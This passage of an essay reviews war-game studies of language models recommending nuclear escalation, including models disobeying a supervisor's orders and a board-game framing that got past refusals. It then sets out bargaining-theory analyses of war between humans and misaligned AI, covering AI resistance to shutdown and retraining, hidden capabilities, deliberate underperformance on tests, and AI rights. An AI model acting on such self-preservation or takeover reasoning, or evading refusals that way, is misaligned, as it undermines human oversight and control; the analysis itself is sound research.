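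Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts', and they shifted when the scenario changed. This remains the most useful comparison of its kind because most later studies have no human players. But both studies used models that are now several generations old, so their results are best read as a record of how those earlier models behaved.

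Xu and colleagues (2025) later tested twelve newer models, including some that reason at length before answering. Fujimoto and Benz report that the extra reasoning did not remove the risk, and that models sometimes disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash much longer crises to manage. The models played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

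Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and an action. The signal did not have to match the action. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions came from a ladder of 30 steps, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave the steps values from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions.

In 95% of the games at least one side reached the step for using tactical nuclear weapons, and in 76% at least one reached the step for threatening a strategic nuclear attack. The 95% figure seems to include threats that rank above tactical use on the ladder, so actual use may have been rarer. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when it was losing. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting line, in about 7% of choices. After a nuclear threat or strike, opponents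 lowered their level of escalation only 25% of the time.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model, Gemini, chose it only once. The other two cases resulted from simulated accidents, which Payne had included by giving any nuclear-level action a 5–15% chance of coming out one to three steps higher than the model had chosen. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one of these games and a campaign of limited nuclear strikes in the other.

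The opponent saw only the action and could not know it was an accident. The side that had the accident sometimes tried to profit from it. After one such accident, Gemini reasoned that its opponent now thought it more reckless than it was, and decided to use that impression to keep its gains.

GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. Without one, it usually held back, reaching a median peak of 175 on the ladder (nuclear posturing), and it lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, its median peak was 900 and it won six of its eight games. In one of these, it showed restraint for 18 turns, then ordered nuclear strikes on the nineteenth and last, just after its opponent had predicted a conventional attack. A military that tested such a system only in open-ended exercises might therefore learn little about the advice it would give during an ultimatum.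 However, Payne attached the deadlines to particular scenarios, so some of the change may have come from other features of those scenarios.

The rules of the game also rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that had chosen the higher step on the escalation ladder generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' choices. A large enough lead in territory won the game, so a model that escalated was partly playing well. The prompts also encouraged dramatic moves by describing one leader as "unpredictable" and fond of bold gestures, and by warning in some scenarios that the opportunity might not come again. Nothing real was at stake, and 21 games are too few to give reliable rates. The models played leaders who make the decisions, whereas a decision-support system would prepare options for someone else.

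### One question, asked in different ways

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, used the model as an adviser, but only for a single decision. A nuclear-armed state, Alpha, is in the last round of a contest with Beta, which has no nuclear weapons and cannot retaliate. The model must recommend a move to Alpha, which is guaranteed victory if it launches a nuclear strike. Touchent varied whether Alpha was losing, level or already winning, and put the question to nine models in four languages, with 30 runs for each combination.

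When the scenario was run in English and Alpha was going to win anyway, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 recommended a launch in every run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 40% of runs. Claude Opus 4.6 never did, but it recommended a launch in 90% of runs when Alpha was losing.

Language made a large difference to some models. With the prompt in Japanese, Sonnet's launch rate fell from 40% to zero when Alpha was winning, and from 93% to 17% when the sides were level. Touchent then used the English prompt for the winning case and told Sonnet which language to reason in. The launch rate was 37% when it was told to reason in Japanese. It was 93% when Sonnet was told to reason in English, more than double the 40% without the instruction, even though it would presumably have reasoned in English anyway. Touchent suggests that Japanese vocabulary is more closely associated with the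 human suffering caused by atomic bombing, but nobody has checked this against the models' training data.

These launch rates do not predict what a model would advise in a real crisis. The prompt described Alpha's leaders as expecting to win, did not mention civilians and removed every military reason for restraint. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models, Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use. Such refusals are a safeguard, but the experiment shows how easily a change of framing gets round them, and military planners routinely describe possible attacks as exercises.

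*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler format, with no opponent and no victory to pursue. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They placed different real states in the decision-maker's role and asked eight models to recommend a course of action. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. Each model answered every version of each scenario five times, with the options in random order, producing about 380,000 answers.

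Each of the eight models recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. Across all models, nuclear threats or use made up 31% of the answers advising North Korea and 10% of those advising the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. Adding sentences about a danger to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike increased the share of nuclear threats or use by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek and four each for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change.

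The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% of the prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an officer who asks once has a 20% chance of seeing that advice, but one who asks five times has a 67% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.8⁵). Staff who already favour a threat could keep asking until the model recommended one.

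Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency alone would not make AI advice safe.

The multiple-choice format left out much of what diplomats do in a crisis, such as sending a private message, consulting allies or asking for more information. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a small sample of prompts, models chose it in 19% of the escalation answers. Across all the topics, they mostly used it to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. No experts answered the same questions, so the results cannot show whether the models are more hawkish than the officials they might advise. A system with its own instructions, documents and tools could also behave differently from the bare models tested.

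### Whether newer models escalate less

All three of the 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2. It recommended a launch in every English run of Touchent's scenario. In Payne's games, it was the most restrained player when there was no deadline, but came close to the top of the escalation ladder when there was one. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, it almost never recommended nuclear use. Differences between the tests seem to affect the results at least as much as which model is tested.

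For the same reason, the studies do not show whether models have become more or less dangerous over time. The rare nuclear strikes of 2024, the frequent ones in Payne's games and the benchmark's 2% are not directly comparable, because the games had different rules and scoring, and none of the 2026 studies put the 2024 models through the same test. The studies do show inconsistency, both between models of similar age and within a single model when the wording, the deadline or the language changes. Developers have since replaced many of the models tested, and the successors would need their own tests.

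Inconsistent advice poses a different danger from consistently aggressive advice. Commanders could learn to discount an adviser that always recommended force. It is harder for them to correct for one that gives sensible advice in training but later recommends a nuclear threat because the situation report contains the word "existential".

### Advice that slows a crisis

Better information can also restrain a commander. Software that compared the three departing vessels with a year of port traffic might have told the admiral that nothing unusual was happening. If it did nine minutes of staff work in one, he would also have more time to think or telephone. Kahn and colleagues treat the *Vincennes* shootdown, in which the crew disregarded the ship's own data, as a case of algorithm aversion. Language models do not always favour force. In the benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation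 in 58% of its answers on escalation.

The best evidence on this side concerns the people who receive the advice. In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves. Across all trials, including those with good advice, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% and the public in 9.0%. In trials with wrong advice, after adjustment for differences between the groups, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still being tested, which is roughly how a sensible user should behave.

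Both groups also failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that people ignore good advice more often than they accept bad advice. This may exaggerate people's aversion to AI advice, because the trials counted seem to include those in which the participant already agreed with the machine and had nothing to change. In the public sample, 702 people had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice. That would produce about 1,560 trials with advice, close to the 1,592 the study counts.

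The cadets' result is encouraging but weak evidence that decision support calms a crisis. The cadets were volunteers who earned a small course bonus. They were also better at the task to begin with, and the study did not test whether training caused the difference. Their task was to match wing shapes against a guide, whereas an admiral judging another government's intentions has no guide. The experiment also could not measure failures to act when a system stays silent. Faster analysis saves time, but commanders can use that time for more attacks as easily as for more thought. Kahn and colleagues call decision-support software a key part of how the United States struck thousands of Iranian targets in a short period.

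### What human approval guarantees

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The admiral's strike, though conventional, would have satisfied such a rule, because he read the recommendation, had the authority to refuse it and gave the order himself. The rule would have established who was responsible, but it would not have given him a way to discover that the warning was wrong.

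A rule meant to protect independent judgement would have to cover what happens before the admiral gives his approval. It could require him to write down his own assessment before he sees the software's ranking, as the participants in the aircraft experiments in effect did. It could give him information from a source independent of the software, as ground radar did for Stanislav Petrov in 1983. It could also require the software to include waiting and contacting the other side among the options, and to show when repeated runs disagree. All of these steps take time, so commanders will be most tempted to skip them in the crises where they matter most.

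Training individual officers will not help if their orders tell them to defer to an AI system. Kahn and colleagues warn that standard procedures could instruct staff to trust such a system more than its accuracy warrants. They think early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to review each target from the Lavender system in Gaza were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept. On that account, an officer who approves a bad target may be applying a mistaken threshold that someone more senior set in advance, rather than showing bias.

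Approval records alone cannot show whether officers check the software's recommendations before approving them. If an officer has approved all 500 recommendations, the software may be excellent or the officer may have stopped checking. An armed force could test this by inserting recommendations it knows are wrong into exercises and counting how many its officers reject.

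## When the AI system is itself a party to the conflict

A conflict with a self-directed AI system would set humans against the software itself, whereas software that gives a commander bad advice still leaves people fighting other people. Nothing like this has happened, and the AI agents that broke into outside organisations' computers in 2026 fell far short of it. The case for taking it seriously rests on theory, mainly political scientists' explanations of why states fight when a deal would leave both better off.

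The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies that theory to AI systems that have goals in conflict with human goals, can anticipate what others will do and plan around it, and have power roughly on a human scale. A much weaker system would pose little danger, and a much stronger one would not need strategy to win. Goldstein uses "war" loosely, for any large-scale, violent and sustained conflict over some goal. The AI side could be one system, many copies of one system, or an organisation of different systems.

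### Why a deal usually beats a war

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight, given that war destroys part of what they are fighting over. His bargaining model applies to any two parties. Suppose humans and an AI system both want control of the world's computing power, which has a total value of 1. Humans have a chance p of winning a war and taking all of it. The war would inflict losses worth a on humans and b on the AI system.

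Humans can then expect p − a from fighting, and the AI system can expect 1 − p − b. A deal that gives humans a share x is better for them than war if x is more than p − a. The AI system gets 1 − x, so the deal is better for it than war if x is less than p + b. If humans have a 60% chance of winning and a and b are both 0.1, every human share between 0.5 and 0.7 is better than war for both sides.

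The range of possible deals is as wide as the combined damage war would do to both sides, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement. The deal need not give the AI system much. If humans had a 95% chance of winning, with the same damage to each side, the AI system would expect to lose more by fighting than it could gain, so it would have no reason to fight even if humans kept everything. The theory therefore offers little insight into weak systems.

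In this model, some deal is always better for both sides than war. Fearon's two main explanations for why wars still happen are that the sides disagree about who would win and that they cannot trust each other to keep a deal.

### Hidden capabilities and opaque reasoning

Suppose humans put their chance of winning a war at 80%, while the AI system puts the humans' chance at 50%. If each side's losses from war would equal 10% of what is in dispute, humans will not accept less than 70% of it and the AI system will not let them have more than 60%, so no division satisfies both. No deal is possible when the humans' estimate of their chance exceeds the AI system's estimate of it by more than the two sides' combined losses from war. Uncertainty alone does not rule out a deal, because two sides that are both very unsure can still agree if both put the humans' chance at 60%.

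Goldstein expects estimates of who would win to differ widely. Test scores measure how many questions a system answers correctly, and nobody knows how to convert them into the odds of winning a conflict. There would be no earlier war of this kind to learn from. Chemical and biological weapons might do nothing to software, and the AI system might fight mainly over data and networks, where states have little experience. Engineers also cannot reliably read a trained model's plans from its internal workings, and the model may behave differently outside the conditions in which they tested it.

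He thinks people would also tend to overrate themselves. Officials who regard AI systems as tools may put the human chance of winning at 100% and so see no reason to offer anything.

The two sides could in principle share information about their abilities, but each has a motive to exaggerate. Proving an ability can also undermine it, because an AI system that demonstrated it could shut down a power grid would show the grid's engineers what to repair. Goldstein recommends better tests of militarily relevant abilities, war games, and more research on interpreting what happens inside models. These measures would help humans estimate an AI system's abilities more accurately. They would work less well against a system that deliberately did badly on the tests, and they would not correct the system's own mistaken estimates.

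### Why a shift in power can defeat a deal

Two sides that agree on their odds of winning may still fight if those odds are about to change. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both would prefer to war fails because one side will later have reason to break it.

Suppose the prize is now worth 1 in every period, and the winner of a war keeps it for good. Each period counts for d times as much as the one before it, so holding the whole prize forever is worth 1/(1−d), which is 10 if d is 0.9. Humans' chance of winning is p1 today, but it will fall to p2 next period because the AI system is improving, and then stay there. Fighting a war reduces humans' payoff by c, whenever they fight it.

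If humans fight now, they can expect p1/(1−d) − c. If they wait, the most the AI system can give them today is the whole of today's prize, worth 1. From the next period the AI system is the stronger bargainer and makes the offers, so it gives humans only what they could get by fighting at that point, which is p2/(1−d) − c. From today's standpoint that is worth d times as much. Humans therefore fight now when

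p1/(1−d) − c > 1 + d(p2/(1−d) − c)

If d = 0.9, c = 0.5 and p1 = 0.8, war now is worth 7.5 to humans. If p2 is 0.3, waiting is worth at most 3.25, so humans fight. If p2 is 0.78, waiting can be worth 7.57, so a deal is possible. The threshold for p2 is about 0.77. The AI system could promise to stay generous after becoming stronger, but nothing would hold it to the promise.

Making war more damaging to humans does little to help. If the damage rises from 0.5 to 3, the dividing line moves only from 0.77 to 0.74, because the prospect of greater damage also weakens humans' position in every later negotiation. How fast power shifts matters much more. If humans' chance of winning still fell from 0.8 to 0.3, but by two percentage points per period over 25 periods, they would never have a reason to attack, because the AI system could always compensate them for the next small loss. That would take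 0.93 of the prize in the first period.

Goldstein cites later work by Fearon that also suggests rational parties may be able to bargain their way through a gradual shift. Goldstein fears that AI capabilities will grow too fast for this. More data and computing power have made models steadily better, some abilities have appeared abruptly, and systems that help design their successors could speed up the process. One of his historical parallels is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor before Iraq could build a bomb. An AI system that expected such a preventive attack would have a reason to strike first.

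Some agreements would themselves shift power. An AI system would be weaker in every later negotiation if it accepted an off-switch, and stronger if it won the right to improve itself. States face the same difficulty when they dispute high ground from which either could shell the other. An off-switch and a halt to self-improvement are what people would most want from a dangerous AI system, but they are among the hardest terms to settle by bargaining once the system is strong enough to refuse. Goldstein therefore proposes capping the growth of capabilities and limiting the use of AI systems to improve AI systems. The arithmetic supports his view that slowing down is valuable, but it does not show how to make competing developers do it.

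### Fewer places to stop

A war between states often stays limited because both sides recognise the same stopping places, such as a river, a border or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling called these focal points. Goldstein illustrates their value with a small game. If both sides limit the war, each gets a payoff of 0.4. If both fight without limits, each gets 0.1. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side does best by matching the other, and with these payoffs it should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so.

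Human enemies often reach that level of confidence because they can hurt each other in the same ways. One government spares the other's cities partly so that the other will spare its own. An AI system might have no cities, civilians or prisoners. Its data centres might be in human cities, so attacking them would kill the people the attack was meant to protect.

Goldstein suggests deliberately creating some symmetry. Humans could publish a "price list", an idea he takes from the physicist Leo Szilard, naming the computing cluster they would destroy in return for the destruction of each human city. They could also give AI systems a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that a war might stay at its border. A territory would give an AI system something to lose, but also a base outside human control, which could raise its chance of winning.

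### The right to contract, own property and sue

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026), Salib and Goldstein look to private law for a way to avoid conflict between AI systems and humans. At present an AI system is its owner's property. A company that finds its system pursuing unwanted goals will retrain or delete it, and courts and police will support the company. A system capable enough to foresee this has a reason to resist, and to treat everyone who might help the company as an opponent.

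In one model, humans and the AI system play a game with two possible moves, one of which is "attack." A side attacks by doing anything that permanently stops the other from pursuing its goals. For humans, this includes shutting down the AI system, retraining it or taking total control of it.

| | AI system attacks | AI system holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI system 0 |
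| **Humans hold back** | Humans 0, AI system 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side doesn't attack, and 1,000 instead of nothing if it does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are invented, and the result depends only on their ranking.

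Threatening to punish the AI system would not change its choice, because it already expects humans to shut it down. A right not to be deleted might help a little. In one version of the game, it raises the AI system's payoff for obeying to 1,500, which is more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and leaves humans with 3,500. But this no longer works if a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, because humans cannot then give the AI system the 1,000 it needs and still keep the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. The right also leaves humans worse off for as long as they honour it, so the AI system would expect them to withdraw it.

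A contract between humans and an AI system not to attack each other would also fail, because a successful attacker would leave no court in which to sue. Salib and Goldstein instead propose much smaller bargains that an ordinary court could enforce. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time. The system would need the right to make contracts, to own property so that nobody could take what it had earned, and to sue for damage so that nobody could dictate terms by threatening to destroy it. Corporations already have all of these rights. The proposal does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious or can suffer.

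Salib and Goldstein would withhold rights to privacy, self-improvement and unlimited copying, each of which could make an AI system more powerful or harder to assess. They take no firm position on political rights, although Goldstein's own paper suggests bringing AI systems into democratic institutions.

In the new game, a completed trade is worth only 3 to each side, but the two sides can trade again, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have won by a surprise attack, and from then on peace is more profitable for both.

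### What the trading game leaves out

That total counts a trade in the distant future as equal to a trade today. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting the future would in general only mean that more trades were needed. This is too optimistic, because discounting can keep the total below 5,000 however many trades there are. If each trade counts for d times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1−d). At d = 0.99 that comes to 300. The total passes 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994.

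How patient each side must be to prefer trade to a surprise attack depends on how often they trade. If they trade once a day, each must value next year at about 80% of this year, which many people and companies do. If they trade once a year, each must hardly discount the future at all. Distrust has the same effect as impatience. If one side thinks there is more than about a 0.06% chance, at each trade, that the relationship will end and leave it with nothing, a surprise attack is worth more to it than trade.

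Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains a stable outcome even when trade is worth more than an attack, because neither side wants to be the only one that held back. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, each must think the other more than 50% likely to keep the peace, but 10% is enough if trade is worth 14,000. Salib and Goldstein recommend granting the rights before AI systems are dangerous, because humans would then be giving up labour they could have had for free, which an AI system could read as a sincere signal.

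Humans must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the economic principle that you can gain by hiring someone who is worse at a job than you are. A lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she could earn $500 in that time, so she gains by paying an accountant $300. An AI system that was better than people at everything might likewise pay them to maintain its servers, if its computing time was worth more on other tasks.

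An AI system has a reason to hire people only if they do not use up whatever it is short of. People can live without advanced chips, so a system short of chips would still gain by hiring them. But people need energy to live, and Salib and Goldstein accept that a system short of energy would do better to seize the world's power supply and let them starve.

They also cite evidence that trade promotes peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite, and Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict. This evidence supports the general mechanism, but it comes from groups of people with broadly similar abilities, none of which could copy its own members or do without its trading partners' labour.

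Salib and Goldstein concede that giving AI systems rights could make an eventual war worse. An AI system might keep the peace while it earned money, use the money to become stronger, and attack when it no longer needed anyone. They would therefore attach duties to the rights. AI systems could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve themselves without human oversight, and they would have to disclose how they used their computing power. The penalty for a breach would depend on how much closer it had brought the system to being uncontrollable, even if the system had not yet harmed anyone. Humans could also prepare a way to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, so that an AI system that attacked would lose something it valued.

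They expect rights to reduce the danger on balance, but that conclusion depends heavily on the first table, in which conflict without rights is practically certain. They acknowledge that other games could describe the starting point, including games in which mutual restraint is already stable. If one of those is more accurate, rights would help less and the risk of strengthening an opponent would matter more.

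### Objections to treating AI as a belligerent

Both papers mostly treat "humans" and "AI systems" as two players, though neither group may act as a single player. Salib and Goldstein reply that copies of one system with identical goals could behave as one decision-maker, and that the first very capable system might discourage investment in others. There is some reason to doubt that copies would act as one, because in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues the same model often produced different answers to the same question about nuclear weapons. Copies with the same training may therefore still need a way to coordinate. Goldstein thinks they could use, for example, online polls, pooled digital money and cyberattacks on members that broke the rules. He adds that a war does not require an AI government, because uncoordinated systems could fight something more like a guerrilla campaign within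 existing states.

Disunity among AI systems makes a large war less likely but peace harder to negotiate, because a deal with one system does not bind the others. Goldstein suggests building AI systems on varied designs so that they find it harder to unite. That fits poorly with his idea of an AI territory, which would give them a reason to organise. Humans are divided as well. A company that shuts down a dangerous system gets most of the benefit, while everyone shares the risk that the system will retaliate.

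Both papers concede that a sufficiently strong AI system would have no need to bargain or trade. Salib and Goldstein answer that such a system would have to be extraordinarily powerful, able to win while losing almost nothing and with no need for the resources that human labour could free up. That may set the bar too high, because a system could prefer conquest even if it expected some losses and still had some use for human labour. Comparative advantage shows that an AI system could gain more by trading with people than by ignoring them, but not that trade would bring it more than taking their land, power stations and factories and using them more efficiently. Nor does it guarantee that people would earn enough to live on.

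Humans might also lose power without anyone attacking. AI systems that can own property and work around the clock could come to own most of an economy through lawful, voluntary trades. In the trading game, this would count as a success, since both sides kept the peace and grew richer. But people who later wanted to change the terms would have much less bargaining power. The proposed duties would slow the AI systems' accumulation of property only if governments could still enforce them against the largest owners.

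Salib and Goldstein doubt that granting AI systems rights too early would do lasting harm. They expect that people would unite to override those rights if the systems did something frightening. This is plausible after a failed attack, but a gradual transfer of wealth might never alarm enough people at once.

People may also lose control of AI in a way that does not resemble war. Bargaining requires an opponent that wants something, understands an offer and can keep an agreement. A system that did enormous damage while pursuing a badly specified goal might be more like a collapsing dam than an enemy state. A more capable system might hide its aims until nobody could stop it, leaving no crisis in which to negotiate. Goldstein answers that his analysis depends on the structure of the conflict and applies to many kinds of AI system. That is fair for systems that plan strategically, but it does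 not show that the most dangerous systems will do so.

The language of war also obscures how much depends on timing. In Salib and Goldstein's game, humans "attack" when they retrain a model or switch it off. Developers routinely do both, easily and without significant resistance. As long as that remains true, the "preventive war" in the power-shift calculation is an ordinary decision to withdraw a product. The comparison to war becomes apt only once developers can no longer reliably shut systems down. Using it earlier could do harm, and Goldstein warns that leaders might one day start a war on AI systems to divert anger about lost jobs.

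### Preventing the conflict from arising

Bargains and rights manage an existing conflict of interest. Alignment, which means giving AI systems goals that agree with human ones, would remove the conflict. If the AI system's goal is for the computing power to be used as humans want, the two sides have nothing to divide, and it does not matter who would win a war.

Developers train goals into an AI system indirectly, by rewarding behaviour, so it can learn goals they did not intend. Salib and Goldstein describe a system that was rewarded in a boat-racing game for hitting targets along the course. It circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets, and never finished the race. Another system learned to collect apples and shields in a world full of monsters, and kept collecting shields in a world without monsters. Even a system with the right final goal might resist shutdown, since it cannot achieve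 the goal once it is off. Nobody has a dependable way to check which goals a system has learned.

Alignment also would not prevent wars between states. Two rival governments could each have a perfectly obedient AI system and still fight, with the same dangers of speed and misread intent that autonomous weapons already bring.

Containment limits what the system can do without changing its goals. Developers can restrict its access to networks, money and tools, monitor its work, keep a means of shutting it down, and prevent it from improving itself unsupervised. In Fearon's terms, this keeps the human chance of winning so high that the AI system gains nothing by fighting. Engineers can also test containment more directly than alignment, by trying to break their own barriers. Good behaviour during a test is weaker evidence about the system's goals, because a system hiding its aims would also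 behave well.

A barrier that contains one AI system may not contain its successor. Salib and Goldstein note that a worldwide off-switch may be infeasible, but that an imperfect one would still help, because even a moderate chance of being shut down makes an attack less attractive to the system. Competition also discourages containment, because a tightly restricted system is less useful to the company or government that pays for it.

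Containment partly conflicts with the rights proposal. Salib and Goldstein count total control as an attack, and they think it gives a capable system a reason to fight back. That reason matters only if the system has some prospect of succeeding, so containment is safest when imposed early. Salib and Goldstein accept that it might be wise, if feasible, to forbid the creation of capable, misaligned systems until alignment improves. Their proposal is for a world where governments have failed to do so and developers have built a system they can neither trust nor reliably switch off.

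## The principles that have been proposed

Most proposed rules for military machines apply to weapons, and a few also cover software that advises commanders. These rules would bind armed forces, so they would largely not cover an AI system with aims of its own.

In September 2009 four academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, unrelated to the Red Cross committee, the ICRC) in Sheffield: the physicist Jürgen Altmann, the roboticist Noel Sharkey and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Rob Sparrow. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) was mainly a list of restrictions for states to discuss. A year later, a majority of the experts at a workshop in Berlin adopted a firmer text, the Berlin Statement. Some participants disagreed with its ethics or its strategy, and others could not endorse it because of the institutions they worked for. By 2014 the committee was calling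 for a binding treaty against developing, testing, producing or using autonomous weapons in any circumstances (ICRAC, 2014).

Other writers expect armed forces to use these weapons and want standards for them. The proposals also differ in what they restrict. Some reserve decisions for people, while others limit what a machine may attack, where it may go, what it may carry or what it does after a fault. A rule that prevents one cause of war may do nothing to prevent another.

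### Who decides to use force

The 2009 statement held that no machine should make "the decision to kill people". The Berlin Statement went further, calling it unacceptable for machines to "control, determine, or decide upon the application of force" and requiring at least one person to be personally responsible and legally accountable for each such decision. A footnote applies this to decisions to kill or injure someone, begin combat between military units, or begin a war.

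The wider wording is better for preventing escalation. A rule about killing people would not stop an autonomous vessel from sinking an uncrewed one, although two governments could easily quarrel over the sinking. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty that would ban machines from choosing which people to kill, and would also oblige states to keep any use of force under meaningful human control. Only the requirement for human control would cover a fight between machines.

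ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay that the committee published but did not endorse, argues that the rule should protect machines too, because violence commits the side that starts it, whatever the target. The essay would ban machines from starting violence against people or property, including other machines. It also counts a machine as determining the use of force if it narrows the options a person chooses from. That would apply to the software that gave the admiral four responses and left out a telephone call.

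The Defense AI and Arms Control Network's *Principles on Military Artificial Intelligence*, a Chinese draft from 2022, comes close to addressing the same problem. Its principles include "meaningful human control" that does not overload the person exercising it, and trustworthy advice from AI systems. An expert group wrote the draft, which does not bind the Chinese government.

These rules depend on which step counts as the decision. A weapon and its crew go through a series of steps between detecting a target and hitting it. CNAS (2021) describes how the US military gradually automated many of these steps, including identifying possible targets, ranking them and timing the shot. If software does all of this and an officer presses a button at the end, the officer has made the decision only nominally.

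A deeper disagreement is whether a commander can decide in advance. The Canberra Working Group set out six principles in *Guiding Principles for the Development and Use of LAWS* (lethal autonomous weapon systems), published by E-International Relations. Under these principles, people are responsible for what a weapon does, including unintended effects they could have foreseen, and a commander may authorise an autonomous mission beforehand. The ICRAC essay calls such advance responsibility a pretence if the commander cannot fully anticipate the circumstances of each attack, even if the weapon is restricted to a certain area and time. A navy could therefore lawfully and properly send out the armed vessel from the first example under the Canberra principles, but not under the essay's.

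Holding commanders responsible gives them a reason to be careful before a mission, but it does nothing to stop an autonomous vessel from firing once it is at sea. That requires a person who can still intervene. Requiring a person to approve each attack would interrupt an exchange of fire between two automated systems, because someone would have to decide to fire back. But it would do little to prevent force from being used more readily when no crew is at risk, since a remotely piloted drone has no crew aboard either.

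It would also prevent only some misidentification. The research organisation CNA (2018) found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces were responsible for in Afghanistan. In one case, troops mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. People made those decisions, and an officer who sees only the picture that misled the software is likely to be misled too.

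Both ICRAC texts also allow some automatic fire. The Berlin Statement allows possible exceptions where automation has long been customary or where there is a compelling need to protect human life from an immediate threat. The essay argues that any credible treaty would have to exempt point defence, meaning guns, missiles or lasers that shoot down weapons just before they hit. It proposes that such systems stay switched off until there is warning of an attack, be supervised continuously and protect only places or vehicles with people inside. These conditions are sensible for a warship, but they would not have prevented every accident, because the Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly jets in 2003 were also defending people against what looked like missiles.

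### What a machine may attack

John Canning, an engineer at a US Navy weapons laboratory, proposed a rule that limits what machines may target instead of requiring a human decision. His paper *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems* proposes to "let the machines target other machines" and "let men target men". An armed robot would destroy weapons by itself, but a human operator would take over for any attack on a person. A dial would switch the robot between the two modes.

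Canning's reasons were cost and civilian safety. If every armed drone needs its own operator to avoid killing someone by accident, large fleets become expensive and slow. A robot that targeted rifles and rocket launchers could warn the people carrying them, perhaps by loudspeaker, to drop the weapons or risk being killed. Canning pointed out that the US Navy already had weapons of this kind. Its CAPTOR mine detected submarines by sound and launched a torpedo at them, but did not attack surface ships. He compared using such weapons to aiming at an archer's bow or arrow rather than at the archer, who may still die.

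That qualification matters a great deal at sea because a patrol boat is a weapon with people aboard, so the vessel that killed two sailors could have been following Canning's rule.

The rule is more useful when the target has no one aboard. Lin-Greenberg's experiments suggest that governments respond more mildly to losing a drone than to losing a crew. But Canning's design would make clashes between drones more likely to escalate, because he wanted an armed robot that came under fire to treat hostile intent as established and "kill the source". In an encounter between two automated systems, that response would turn a single shot into an exchange of fire.

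The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, in an essay for the Hoover Institution, start from the law of war, which requires that a weapon be able to distinguish military targets from civilians and that the civilian harm from an attack not be excessive compared with its military advantage. They therefore reject weapons that aim at other weapons without taking account of civilians nearby. They expect some state, possibly China or Russia, to build or sell a weapon that simply finds the source of enemy fire and shoots back, and they think the United States would regard it as unlawful. They are concerned about civilians near the gunman, such as a family next door. The same legal tests would allow the weapon to fire back at a lone drone over open water.

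The Canberra group also starts from humanitarian law, as did the governments that affirmed eleven principles in Geneva in 2019. Its rules would limit the harm from a battle but do not cover whether the battle should have begun.

A restriction can also concern the purpose of an attack. The Chinese draft opens with the principle that states should use military AI for national defence and oppose its use for aggression. This would be hard to apply to a territorial dispute, because both governments would say they were defending their own territory. A rule against firing first is more exact, but it fails if a sensor wrongly reports an attack, because the software would then fire first in response to an attack that had not happened.

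### Where a machine may go

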